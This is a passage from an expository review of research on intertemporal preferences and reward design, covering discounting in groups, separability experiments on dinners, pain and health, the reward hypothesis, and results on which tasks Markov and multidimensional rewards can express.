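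Critics in a neighboring field have questioned the method of removing the feature that supposedly drives a bias. Ryan Oprea had earlier asked people to value lotteries and matching sure amounts, and found similar mistakes in both. Critics replied that the similarity came from the three quarters of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. Oprea responds that the pattern persists on average among the rest, and that their median answer is a poor summary because the answers are heavily skewed. A similar worry could apply to the shrinking payments, since someone may understand a delay but misunderstand an unfamiliar instruction about shrinking. The results on uncertainty and on arithmetic do not depend on those questions.

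Responses to advice can also help distinguish errors from preferences. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow an expert's advice to be more patient. This suggests that some people are not content with their own answers. It matters when acting on another person's behalf, because a model fitted to her choices would copy her errors as well as her preferences.

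### Groups whose members are all stationary

Groups can break stationarity even if no member does and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, value each unit of a shared payment equally, and decide by averaging their values. They can have 10 now or 13 next period. The patient one values the 13 at 11.7 and the impatient one at 6.5, for an average of 9.1, so the group takes the 10. Now delay both payments by five periods:

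10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2 ≈ 3.11

13 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶)/2 ≈ 3.56

The group now prefers the 13, because the impatient member cares so little about anything five periods away that the patient one effectively decides. The group's discount factor from one period to the next starts at 0.7, rises to 0.88 by the sixth period and approaches 0.9.

The group's ranking still has Debreu's additive form and loses only the constant discount factor. The same arithmetic can mislead experimenters, because averaging over people with different constant discount factors makes discounting look hyperbolic. Enke and colleagues therefore estimated β separately for each person in their delay experiments.

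After five periods the group faces the original choice again. If it still averages its members' current values, it takes the 10 and abandons its plan. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed that this problem is general. If members' discount factors differ at all, the group's choices will be inconsistent under every method of combining utilities that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one member dictate.

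Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this conclusion conflates the properties that Halevy distinguishes. Group preferences cannot be stationary, but they can be dynamically consistent if the group gives up time invariance. In the example, the group could keep judging by the values its members had at the start. After five periods, the patient member's values would count about 19 times as much as the impatient member's (0.59 to 0.031). The group would keep to its plan, but the impatient member would have almost no say in a choice that matters to her as much as the first one did. Millner and Heal argue that the members' preferences don't determine whether a group should be consistent or time invariant.

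### Combining objectives with different discount factors

The same difficulty arises inside a single agent that pursues several goals. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can either work or play at every step. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds the two discounted totals, the possible plans have these values:

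- Play forever: 1.00
- Work forever: 3.00
- Play once, then work forever: 3.20
- Play twice, then work forever: 3.18

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same four values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which it ranks as the worst of the four plans. No Markov reward can make the best plan uniquely best here, because the state doesn't record whether the agent has already played.

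Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The theorem assumes that preferences concern lotteries over situations and ways of acting from then on, regardless of earlier history, and it requires:

- The vNM axioms, both for each objective and for the combined preferences.
- Dynamic consistency: after an action, the agent ranks ways of continuing just as it did before the action. This applies to each objective and to the combination.
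- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
- Two technical conditions: the method must handle any set of objectives that obey these axioms, and each objective must be able to affect the result.

No combined preferences meet all these requirements if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The axioms do not require the combined preferences to match one objective's preference when all the other objectives are indifferent. Pitis omitted this requirement so that an agent serving several people could go against the wishes of a sociopath among them.

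The proof compares two ways of valuing a continuation. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. By the recursion from the previous section, dynamic consistency gives each objective a discount factor, γ₁ or γ₂, and gives the combination a factor γ. Suppose one continuation is better than another by Δ₁ on the first objective and by Δ₂ on the second. Before the action that leads to them, the difference in combined value is

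w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂

if we discount each objective and then combine them. If we combine them first and then discount, it is

γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

These must be equal for every pair of continuations. A pair that differs only on the first objective gives γ = γ₁, and a pair that differs only on the second gives γ = γ₂, so the two objectives must have the same discount factor. This is still true if the discount factors vary with the situation and action, because the argument applies to each action separately.

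Pitis's repair lets the weights depend on history. After each action, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one step they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working, as it planned.

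The combined reward is no longer Markov in the original situation, because the agent earns 0.25 instead of 0.5 the second time it plays. One extra number per objective, updated at every step, is enough to make the reward Markov again, so the agent doesn't need to remember its whole history. This takes much less memory than the history-dependent reward that Bowling and colleagues construct for arbitrary goals. The theorem doesn't determine what discount factor the combination should have. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against answering it by choosing whatever value seems to work.

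This solution has the same drawback as the consistent group. The preferences at the first step determine everything that follows, and the objective with the lower discount factor gradually loses its influence. Pitis considers this a strong case against requiring full dynamic consistency over long periods, since people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever. One alternative is to reset the weights every N steps. Another, which Pitis calls historical discounting, makes each new weight a mixture of the inherited weight, with share η, and a fresh one.

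Pitis tries this on an agent whose taste shifts over ten steps from constant play to playing once every ten steps. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its initial preferences, but its new taste never has any effect. With η = 0, it follows its current preferences at each step and plays five times in a row before settling into the new pattern, which is worth only 2.635 by its initial preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. A small departure from consistency therefore lowers the value by the initial preferences by about 3 percent and lets the later preferences eventually determine the agent's behavior.

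## 1987 to 2026: experiments on whether moments of a life can be valued separately

The experiments on stationarity don't undermine most of the additive form, because adding rewards across periods depends on a different axiom, separability. To test separability, an experimenter offers a person two futures that share an outcome in some period, replaces that outcome with another in both, and checks whether the person's preference changes. Psychologists and economists have used this and related tests on dinners, pain, health and money. Many people violate separability, but it is harder to tell how many of them are making a mistake.

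### Improvement and spread

A discounted sum with a factor below 1 is highest when a fixed set of outcomes is ordered from best to worst. *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (Loewenstein and Sicherman, 1991) found that 83 percent of respondents preferred the opposite order for their pay, choosing a salary that rose over five years from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The falling salary is worth more because the worker can save the early surplus and earn interest on it. At 5 percent interest, with each year's pay arriving at the start of the year, she could spend exactly what the rising salary would have paid her and still be about $890 better off in present value.

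A preference for improvement is compatible with separability. These workers' preference for the rising salary can be represented by a sum that gives later years more weight, so it violates only impatience.

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, report choices that no set of weights fits. Of 95 Harvard students, 86 percent preferred a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant to one at a local Greek restaurant. Of those, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the plan also included the Greek dinner in the other month, 57 percent put the French dinner second. An additive model would have to weight the earlier month more to fit the first choice and less to fit the second. The same thing happened when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights, so mentioning it barely changed the options.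 The students apparently ranked the same two futures differently once the description listed both evenings, and no theory of preferences over futures, additive or otherwise, can accommodate that.

Loewenstein published a cleaner test in 1987. Most of 37 Yale students preferred a French dinner on the second of three weekends rather than the first, if they ate at home on the other two. When both plans included a lobster dinner on the third weekend, 54 percent preferred the French dinner on the first.

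Loewenstein and Prelec repeated this with 51 visitors to a Chicago science museum, spreading the dinners over five weekends. When neither plan included lobster, 88 percent preferred the French dinner on the third weekend to the French dinner on the first. When both plans included lobster on the fifth weekend, 51 percent preferred the French dinner on the first. So at least 20 of the 51 visitors changed their minds because of the lobster dinner, which was the same in both plans.

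The extra weekends rule out one simple explanation, that people care about each dinner and also about the change from one weekend to the next. Every plan has dinner at home on the fourth weekend, so under that explanation the lobster would add the same amount to both plans. Counting last night's dinner as part of tonight's step was enough to give the diner who wanted variety a Markov reward, but it would not be enough for these visitors.

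Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people compare a sequence with an even spread of the same total utility. After each period, let d be what the even spread would have delivered so far minus what the sequence has actually delivered. The value of the sequence is

V = Σu + βΣd + σΣ|d|

A positive β is a liking for improvement, and a negative σ is a dislike of unevenness. Let dinner at home count as 0, French as 1 and lobster as 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3. The three-weekend plans then have these values:

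- French, home, home: 0.6
- Home, French, home: 0.8
- French, home, lobster: 2.8
- Home, French, lobster: 2.6

This reproduces the reversal. Every d depends on the total for the whole sequence, so one cannot calculate the value of a weekend without knowing the other weekends.

The formula also requires a definite beginning and end, and people's answers depend on where the question puts them. Another 48 visitors were asked to schedule one weekend with old friends and one with an irritating aunt. When the visits were a week apart, 90 percent chose to see the aunt first, but only 52 percent did when they were 26 weeks apart. In another question, visitors with two coupons for fancy dinners and no deadline planned to use the second after a median of 8 weeks. With a two-year deadline, the median was 26 weeks. A deadline only removes options, so it should not make anyone wait longer. People seem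 to have spread the dinners over whatever interval the question mentioned, which makes it hard to interpret their answers as settled preferences.

### Habit and satiation

People may prefer improvement because they get used to what they have and then notice changes from it. In 1973 the economists Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal built a growth model in which utility depends on current consumption and on a weighted average of past consumption.

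Suppose a person's utility each year is the square root of the difference between her consumption that year and half her consumption the year before. She can consume 6 this year and 10 next year, or 10 and then 6. If she consumed nothing last year, the rising plan is better, with a total utility of 5.10 against 4.16. If she consumed 12 last year, the falling plan is better, with 3 against 2.65, because consuming only 6 this year would give her no utility until next year. Her ranking of the two plans depends on last year's consumption, so it violates separability.

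Past consumption breaks separability only if it changes how much a further unit of consumption is worth, which it does here because of the square root. If utility were consumption minus half of last year's consumption, the total would still be a weighted sum of each year's consumption, with extra weight on the last year.

After a year of high consumption, habit makes another unit of consumption worth more, and satiation makes it worth less. To illustrate satiation, suppose half of yesterday's meal still counts today, and a meal is worth the amount by which it raises the square root of the total. A meal of size 4 is then worth 2 to someone who ate nothing yesterday, but only 1.04 to someone who had the same meal yesterday. In models of both habit and satiation, one number summarizes everything that matters about past consumption, and an agent that keeps track of it can still add up rewards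 over time.

### Pain as people live it and remember it

Addition seems most natural for pain. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use the example of painful daily injections. If the patient neither gets used to the injections nor becomes more sensitive to them, anyone who agrees that nine injections differ from seven by the pain of two is adding the pain of each injection. Fredrickson and Kahneman also defend the weaker principle that more misery should always make an experience worse.

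*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which most people violated even the weaker principle. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The researchers varied which trial came first. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the two to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

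During the trials the students reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. It fell by at least 2 points in the extra 30 seconds for 21 of the 32 students, and 17 of those 21 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a second experiment, in which people did not report their discomfort, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial. Ignorance of the duration does not explain the choices, because 17 of the 32 students in the first experiment correctly said which trial had lasted longer, and the students' judgments of duration had little relation to their choices.

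In earlier work, people had judged a stranger's discomfort from ratings at five-minute intervals. They considered an episode rated 2, 5, 8 much worse than one rated 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second only adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first. The ratings sum to 15 and 19, so adding them would rank the second episode as worse. The average of the worst and last ratings is 8 for the first episode and 6 for the second, which matches the judgments. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule.

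*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results on the peak-end rule. Peaks and ends correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations, and duration had essentially no effect. But the simple average over all moments predicted the evaluations about as well. An average would also favor the longer trial in the cold water, because the last 30 seconds were milder than the rest. The neglect of duration therefore seems better established than any special role for peaks and ends.

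The peak-end rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites one study in which peaks and ends lost their predictive power after somewhere between three and seven weeks. In another study, people rated whole ordinary days. The average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted their ratings, and endings made almost no difference.

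Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer trial a mistake. They do not believe that someone who had just spent 60 seconds in the cold water would turn down a dry towel to keep a hand in slightly warmer water. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the students would rank the same two futures one way in the moment and the opposite way from memory. A better memory could be worth some extra pain, because a person may remember the trial for years, and a sum that included those years might favor the longer trial. The researchers doubt that the students considered this, because nobody mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile.

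Doctors could face the same conflict. Few patients would agree in advance to more pain just to remember a procedure as less unpleasant, but Kahneman and colleagues expected that patients who had experienced both versions would generally ask for the longer one. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) discusses whether doctors should then prolong the pain. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that this question might have no simple answer.

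### Whether years of health add up

Health economists routinely add up periods of life. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a number for the person's state of health, where full health counts as 1. The value of a treatment is the number of QALYs it adds.

Early tests compared people's ratings of a whole course of health with the sum of their ratings for its parts. The results conflicted, and the method depends on an assumed discount rate. Bleichrodt and Filko (2008), in *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time*, instead tested the preference condition that justifies adding the ratings. They asked 60 students in Rotterdam about lives made up of three 20-year periods, using four fairly mild health states.

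In one test, the first option gave a middling state for the first 20 years. The second gave full health for those years with probability p and the worst of the four states otherwise. For the middle 20 years, both options had the same odds of the same two states, and the last 20 years were identical. The researchers searched for the p at which a student found the options equally good, then improved the middle years in both options and searched again. If the values of health in each period add up, p stays the same. This requirement that p stay the same resembles additive independence, but also allows for people who do not weight outcomes strictly by their probabilities.

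In all three tests of this kind, the median p hardly changed, but individual answers changed a great deal. Of the 57 students in the analysis, only 4 changed p by at most 0.08 in every test, and 19 changed it by more than that every time. With a limit of 0.13, 12 students stayed within it in every test.

Some of this is noise, because students who answered one of the questions twice differed from their first answer by a median of 0.06. But if normally distributed noise of that size were the only cause, about 14 students should have stayed within 0.08 in all three tests. Most of the individual violations are probably real, and they cancel out in the medians because they go in different directions. So the sum may be good enough for a health ministry's decisions and still misrepresent an individual patient's preferences. The multiplicative form did better, since its condition, utility independence,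 held to within 0.13 in at least three of four tests for 35 of the 57 students.

Bleichrodt and Filko do not regard the violations as irrational. A person might take a gamble that offers some years of good health if she will be in poor health the rest of the time, and refuse the same gamble if she will be in good health. It seems hard to call these choices a mistake.

### Good years that come together

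Experiments with money have found a more uniform pattern. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 413 Danish adults chose between two kinds of lottery that paid on two dates. One kind always paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other. The other kind paid either large amounts on both dates or small amounts on both. The researchers also measured each person's attitudes to delay and to risk at a single date, because these affect the same choices.

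Participants generally disliked the second kind of lottery more than those two attitudes could explain. For example, an even chance of 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 kroner at both has an expected total of 3,950 kroner. The researchers estimated that a typical participant would give up 1,522 kroner of that total to get rid of the risk, while someone with the same attitude to risk at a single date but no correlation aversion would give up 910.

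The fitted model implies that only about 5 percent of the Danes were indifferent to correlation or liked it, but that figure depends partly on the formula the model assumes. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured attitudes to correlation without assuming a formula and also found aversion on average. But the published version, *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (2024), reports that many participants were insensitive to correlation. Most also reacted differently to positive and negative correlation, which violates expected utility as well as additivity. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024) used a different method and also found strong evidence of correlation aversion.

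These results count against discounted expected utility but not against adding up periods when the future is certain.

### The shape of a life

In 1991 the philosopher David Velleman argued that a person's well-being at each moment does not settle how good her life is as a whole. If one life rises from deprivation to success and another contains equally good moments in reverse order, most people would call the first life better. Velleman explained this by saying that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, though giving later years more weight would produce the same ranking. For example, ten unhappy years of marriage might end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or the couple might learn from their troubles and be happy together. The moments could be equally good in both lives, but the ten years would be a waste if the couple divorced and a foundation for their later happiness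 if they stayed together.

A defender of addition can reply that people who picture the improving life also picture hope and pride in it, which are good moments and belong in the sum. Velleman stipulates that his examples contain no such difference, but it is hard to imagine two lives while holding every feeling in them equal. The experiments on improving sequences have the same weakness, since looking forward to a French dinner is itself pleasant.

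Other examples rely less on feelings. Suppose a woman promises on Monday to help a friend move house on Saturday. She would rather help than go to the beach, but if she had made no promise, she would rather go to the beach. Both futures in each comparison contain the same Monday, yet changing that Monday reverses her preference about Saturday, so her preferences are not separable.

Fairness and unfinished projects also give people sensible reasons to value one moment differently depending on others. A parent with two children and one concert ticket each month would rather take each child once than either child twice, just as the diner would rather have each cuisine once. A second year of building a bridge is worth a lot if it follows a first year, but nothing otherwise.

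### Redescribing the moments

A supporter of separability can answer that these examples describe the moments in too little detail. They would describe Saturday's outcome as "keeping a promise", "breaking a promise" or "a free day at the beach", instead of just "helping" or "the beach". Each outcome can then have one value, and the sum of the values matches the preferences again.

Formally, a ranking of futures can always be represented as a sum of values for separate moments if each moment's outcome includes what came before. For example, two evenings with two possible dinners each make four futures. If the second evening's outcome includes the first dinner, it has four possibilities, such as "Thai after Italian", and each belongs to exactly one future. Any ranking of the four futures can then be represented by giving the first evening a value of 0 and giving the second evening's outcomes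 higher numbers for preferred futures.

Redescribing a meal as "Thai after Italian" preserves separability, but it also weakens the axiom. Separability rules out choices only if the same outcome can occur in different futures, and "Thai after Italian" cannot occur after a Thai meal. With enough redescription, no choice could violate the axiom, so accepting it implies nothing about a person's preferences. Debreu's theorem also no longer applies, because it assumes that any outcome in one period can be combined with any outcome in another. A kept promise on Saturday, for example, cannot be combined with a past in which no promise was made.

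Limiting how outcomes can be redescribed can preserve some of the axiom's content. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. "Keeping a promise" passes this test and applies to many futures, so the axiom still makes predictions, for example that the value of keeping the promise does not depend on what the woman had for dinner on Wednesday. The museum visitors are harder to accommodate, because the description of their first weekend would have to mention a lobster dinner four weeks later, or the description of the lobster weekend would have to include when the French dinner took place. The more the descriptions include about other times, the closer the reward comes to a history-dependent one, which can represent any vNM preferences.

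Redescription also changes what the numbers measure. In Velleman's example, one could count the value of the marriage's recovery in the year its benefits appeared. The sum would then be right, but that year's number would no longer measure how well the person was doing at the time.

### Violations that cost something

Some departures from the standard model let a person lose money through her own choices. One example is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who is due to receive $100 in 30 days. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

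1. Today she pays $1 to exchange it for $110 in 31 days.
2. On day 30 she pays $1 to change back.

She ends up with the $100 she started with and has paid $2 to undo her own plan. If she had foreseen the second exchange, she would have refused the first, so she loses money only if she is somewhat naive as well as inconsistent.

Now consider the diner, who has booked Italian tonight and Thai tomorrow.

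1. Tonight someone offers to change tomorrow's booking to Italian for a small fee. She refuses, because she wants variety.
2. Tomorrow she gets the same offer. She has just had Italian, still wants variety, and refuses again.

Her ranking of tomorrow's dinners depends on what she eats tonight, but once tonight is over, neither the ranking nor her plan changes. Her plan stays the same only if she keeps taking the past into account. If on the second evening she ignores what she ate the night before and simply prefers Italian, she will pay to change the booking that she refused to change a day earlier. A machine that chooses her dinners without keeping a record of them could make the same mistake.

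A preference doesn't deserve respect just because it is safe from this kind of loss. The students in the cold water chose consistently, and would have got 30 more seconds of pain as a result. So a designer also has to ask whether the person would stand by the preference after seeing both futures described in full. The woman with the promise and the parent with the ticket presumably would. The workers who chose rising salaries might too, if they doubt that they would save the early surplus, since the more valuable plan isn't really open to them in that case. A designer needs to check even a taste for variety at the time, because people tend to pick more variety when they choose several items at once for later than when they choose one at a time.

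## 2004 to 2021: the reward hypothesis and its first counterexamples

Many of the preferences in these experiments do not fit a sum of rewards, but reinforcement learning researchers have long assumed that any goal does. Sutton stated this assumption as a hypothesis in 2004, proposing that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Michael Littman taught the idea in a 2017 lecture, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

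Bowling and colleagues explain why the reward hypothesis matters. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and Sutton gave nearly the same definition in an AIhub interview. If every goal amounts to maximizing a sum of rewards, a program that could maximize any reward could pursue any goal. Fully solving reinforcement learning would then produce artificial intelligence, although the designer would still have to find the right reward.

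### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed a second hypothesis, that intelligence and the abilities that go with it serve to maximize reward. In their example, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually run a pebble-collecting corporation.

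This claim is about where intelligence comes from, while the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, so either could be true without the other. For example, an agent might become intelligent by collecting pebbles even if no Markov reward can express the diner's taste for variety.

The paper drew criticism quickly. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the paper's thesis so vague that it means almost nothing, and Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that maximizing reward fails to explain learning, language and much else. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that a single reward can give rise to knowledge and imitation, but argue that many abilities involve several objectives at once. Someone who wants to persuade a friend, for example, usually also wants to keep the friend's trust. Vamplew and colleagues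 would therefore replace the single number with a vector containing one number for each objective.

Silver and his coauthors wrote that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting rules out some compromises. Suppose a self-driving car has three plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and energy saving. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced plan is always worth 4 and one of the other two is always worth at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced plan, though a passenger might well prefer it.

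The example is a problem for weighted sums, but it does not show that scalar reward is insufficient. A passenger who judges each trip by its lower score values the plans at 0, 0 and 4. If she ranks lotteries by the expected value of that score, she obeys the vNM axioms, so a history-dependent reward can express her preferences. A strict priority is harder to accommodate. Someone who would accept no loss of safety, however small or unlikely, for any gain in speed violates continuity, and no utility function represents her preferences. Bowling and colleagues answer proposals for vector rewards in general by noting that the extra expressiveness requires violating at least one axiom of their theorem.

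Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, so they doubt that any fixed exchange rate between food and water could describe what it wants. This seems weak evidence against a single reward, because a Markov reward can depend on the animal's state, which includes hunger. Their practical arguments are better, and would hold even if a single reward could express every goal. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and people can inspect the trade-offs it makes.

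### Three kinds of task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) turned the reward hypothesis into a mathematical question. In its setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent only through rewards. The environment has finitely many states, and a policy assigns one action to each state. Rewards must be Markov, and the discount factor is part of the environment.

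People often define a task by its best policy, such as reaching a goal square as fast as possible. If the grid also contains a fire, this definition does not distinguish a robot that never moves from one that walks straight into the flames. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three kinds of task that can contain more detail:

- A set of acceptable policies. Rewards express the set if all acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns, as long as each does better than every unacceptable policy.
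- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks policies, possibly leaving some pairs unranked, and the expected returns must match her ranking.
- An ordering of histories. Alice ranks sequences of a fixed number of states and actions, and the discounted sums of rewards along them must match. For example, she might want a robot to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least to reach an intermediate target in under twenty.

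They proved that for each kind of task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward can express. In 2026, Abel and Ho informally restated the result for sets of policies and wrote that every finite environment has such a task, which is too strong. In an environment with one state, Alice can express any set of policies by giving a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others.

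### Two counterexamples with two rooms

The theorem needs only two rooms, left and right, with actions 1 and 2 available in each. Policy 21 takes action 2 in the left room and action 1 in the right room, and the other policies are named the same way. Actions 1 and 2 earn rewards l₁ and l₂ in the left room, and r₁ and r₂ in the right room. The robot starts in the left room.

In the first counterexample, a robot that takes action 2 in the left room stays there forever. Alice accepts only policy 21. But policies 21 and 22 both earn l₂ at every step, so each has a return of l₂/(1 − γ), and her task requires

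l₂/(1 − γ) > l₂/(1 − γ)

No number satisfies this. The policies differ only in a room that the robot never enters.

A person can reasonably care about such things. An employer may want a guard who would raise the alarm in a fire, even if there is never a fire. However, if policy 21 had any chance of leading the robot into the right room, Alice could express her task with a reward of 1 for action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right, and 0 for everything else. Under Bowling and colleagues' definition, Alice's task is not a goal, because they define goals by preferences over what happens, and the same things happen under both policies.

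The second counterexample is more serious. The robot now changes rooms at every step, whatever it does, and Alice wants it to do different things in the two rooms. Policies 12 and 21 are acceptable, and 11 and 22 are not. The return of policy 12 is

(l₁ + γr₂)/(1 − γ²)

and the other returns have the same form. Policy 12 must do better than policy 11, so

l₁ + γr₂ > l₁ + γr₁, which gives r₂ > r₁

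Policy 21 must do better than policy 22, so

l₂ + γr₁ > l₂ + γr₂, which gives r₁ > r₂

These requirements contradict each other, as in the example of the diner who wanted a different cuisine each night. The robot example covers all three kinds of task, because dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones is a simple ordering, and ranking two-step histories leads to the same inequalities. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the rule for moving between the rooms would not remove the contradiction. The preferences violate memorylessness, because the better action in the right room depends on what the robot did in the left one.

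More generally, a Markov reward constrains how the returns of different policies relate. Here the returns of 12 and 21 always have the same sum as those of 11 and 22, so if 12 and 21 are both best, the other two must be equally good. Because of this constraint, a Markov reward can express some tasks of the first kind only in their loose version. If Alice accepts every policy except 22, she cannot give the three acceptable policies equal returns without giving 22 the same return. But if action 1 always earns 1, action 2 always earns 0 and γ is 0.9, the returns of 11, 12, 21 and 22 are 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0, which satisfies the loose version.

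Other tasks of this kind are easy to find. DeepMind's summary of *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If both routes are best, both directions must be equally good at every square along the way. A robot that keeps reversing direction then earns just as much reward without ever getting around the grid.

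Including the robot's last action in the state would solve both problems, just as including last night's dinner did for the diner. Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work in 2022 resolved the second counterexample by constructing such a state. The example therefore shows that a reward can be too simple for a given description of the state, but not whether a richer description would be practical.

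### Finding the reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight on each reward is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. For policy 12 in the second example, with γ = 0.9, the return is 5.26l₁ + 4.74r₂. Every comparison that Alice's task requires is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm uses a linear program to find rewards that satisfy all the comparisons by the largest possible margin. If no positive margin is possible, Alice's task is inexpressible.

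For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm can skip most comparisons. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but only eight differ from a given policy in exactly one state. If two policies are acceptable, the algorithm only needs to compare them with their unacceptable neighbors, of which there are at most 16, instead of with all 79 unacceptable policies. This works because one can improve any policy that is not optimal by changing its action in one state at a time. Improving an unacceptable policy this way until it becomes the best one must pass through one of these neighbors just before entering the acceptable set. If the acceptable policies do better than all those neighbors, they also do better than every other unacceptable policy.

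The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an ordering of policies, it grows roughly with the cube of the number of comparisons. But the task itself can be very large, since an environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion policies. The algorithm also requires that rewards can be any numbers. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems.

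Alice must also know the environment. Suppose that in one world, action 1 keeps the robot in its current room and action 2 moves it to the other room, while in a second world these effects are swapped. Alice wants the robot to take action 1 in the left room and action 2 in the right room. If it does, it settles in the left room in the first world and in the right room in the second. If rewards depend only on the room, the left room must have a higher reward than the right room in the first world and a lower one in the second, so no single reward function works in both.

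Abel and colleagues tested how often tasks are expressible by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments and task settings. The environments usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets got larger and as the policies in them became less alike. The share was higher under the loose version. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

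If every policy has some chance of reaching every state, a Markov reward can make two policies the only acceptable ones exactly when they differ in only one state. If they differ in more, policies that combine their actions tie with them, as 11 and 22 did. In an environment with 81 policies, one random pair in ten differs in only one state. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so this figure doesn't measure how often a Markov reward fails in practice.

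In another experiment, a standard learning program had to cross a grid with a fire in it, where its moves often slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and used their algorithm to design a reward for them. The program found an acceptable policy faster with this reward than with the usual one, which gave +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire and encouraged slightly different behavior. The comparison is biased toward the designed reward, because someone had to know good policies before the algorithm could construct it.

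Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by policies for a similar reason. A goal that already specifies what to do in every state leaves the agent little to work out, whereas intelligence should involve finding out how to achieve a goal. But a designer may find it easier to recognize acceptable behavior than to assign numbers. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and his coauthors on how hard it is to set a meaningful penalty for a robot scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

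### Several rewards with minimum levels

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) showed that vector rewards can handle the second counterexample. The agent receives several rewards, and a policy is acceptable if its expected return on each reward reaches the minimum set for that reward. Two rewards are enough for the task of doing different things in the two rooms. The first gives 1 for action 2 in either room and 0 for action 1, with a minimum return of 2. The second gives −1 for action 2 and 0 for action 1, with a minimum return of −8. The return on the first reward must therefore be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 have returns of 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10 on that reward, so only 12 and 21 qualify.

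Miura proves that every set of acceptable policies of the kind Abel and colleagues studied can be expressed by some collection of rewards and minimums, with one exception. As in the first counterexample, no collection works if the set accepts one policy and rejects another that takes the same actions in the same states equally often. In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The points for deterministic policies are corners of the region that all policies occupy. A flat cut can separate each unacceptable policy's corner from the acceptable policies, and each cut corresponds to one reward and its minimum.

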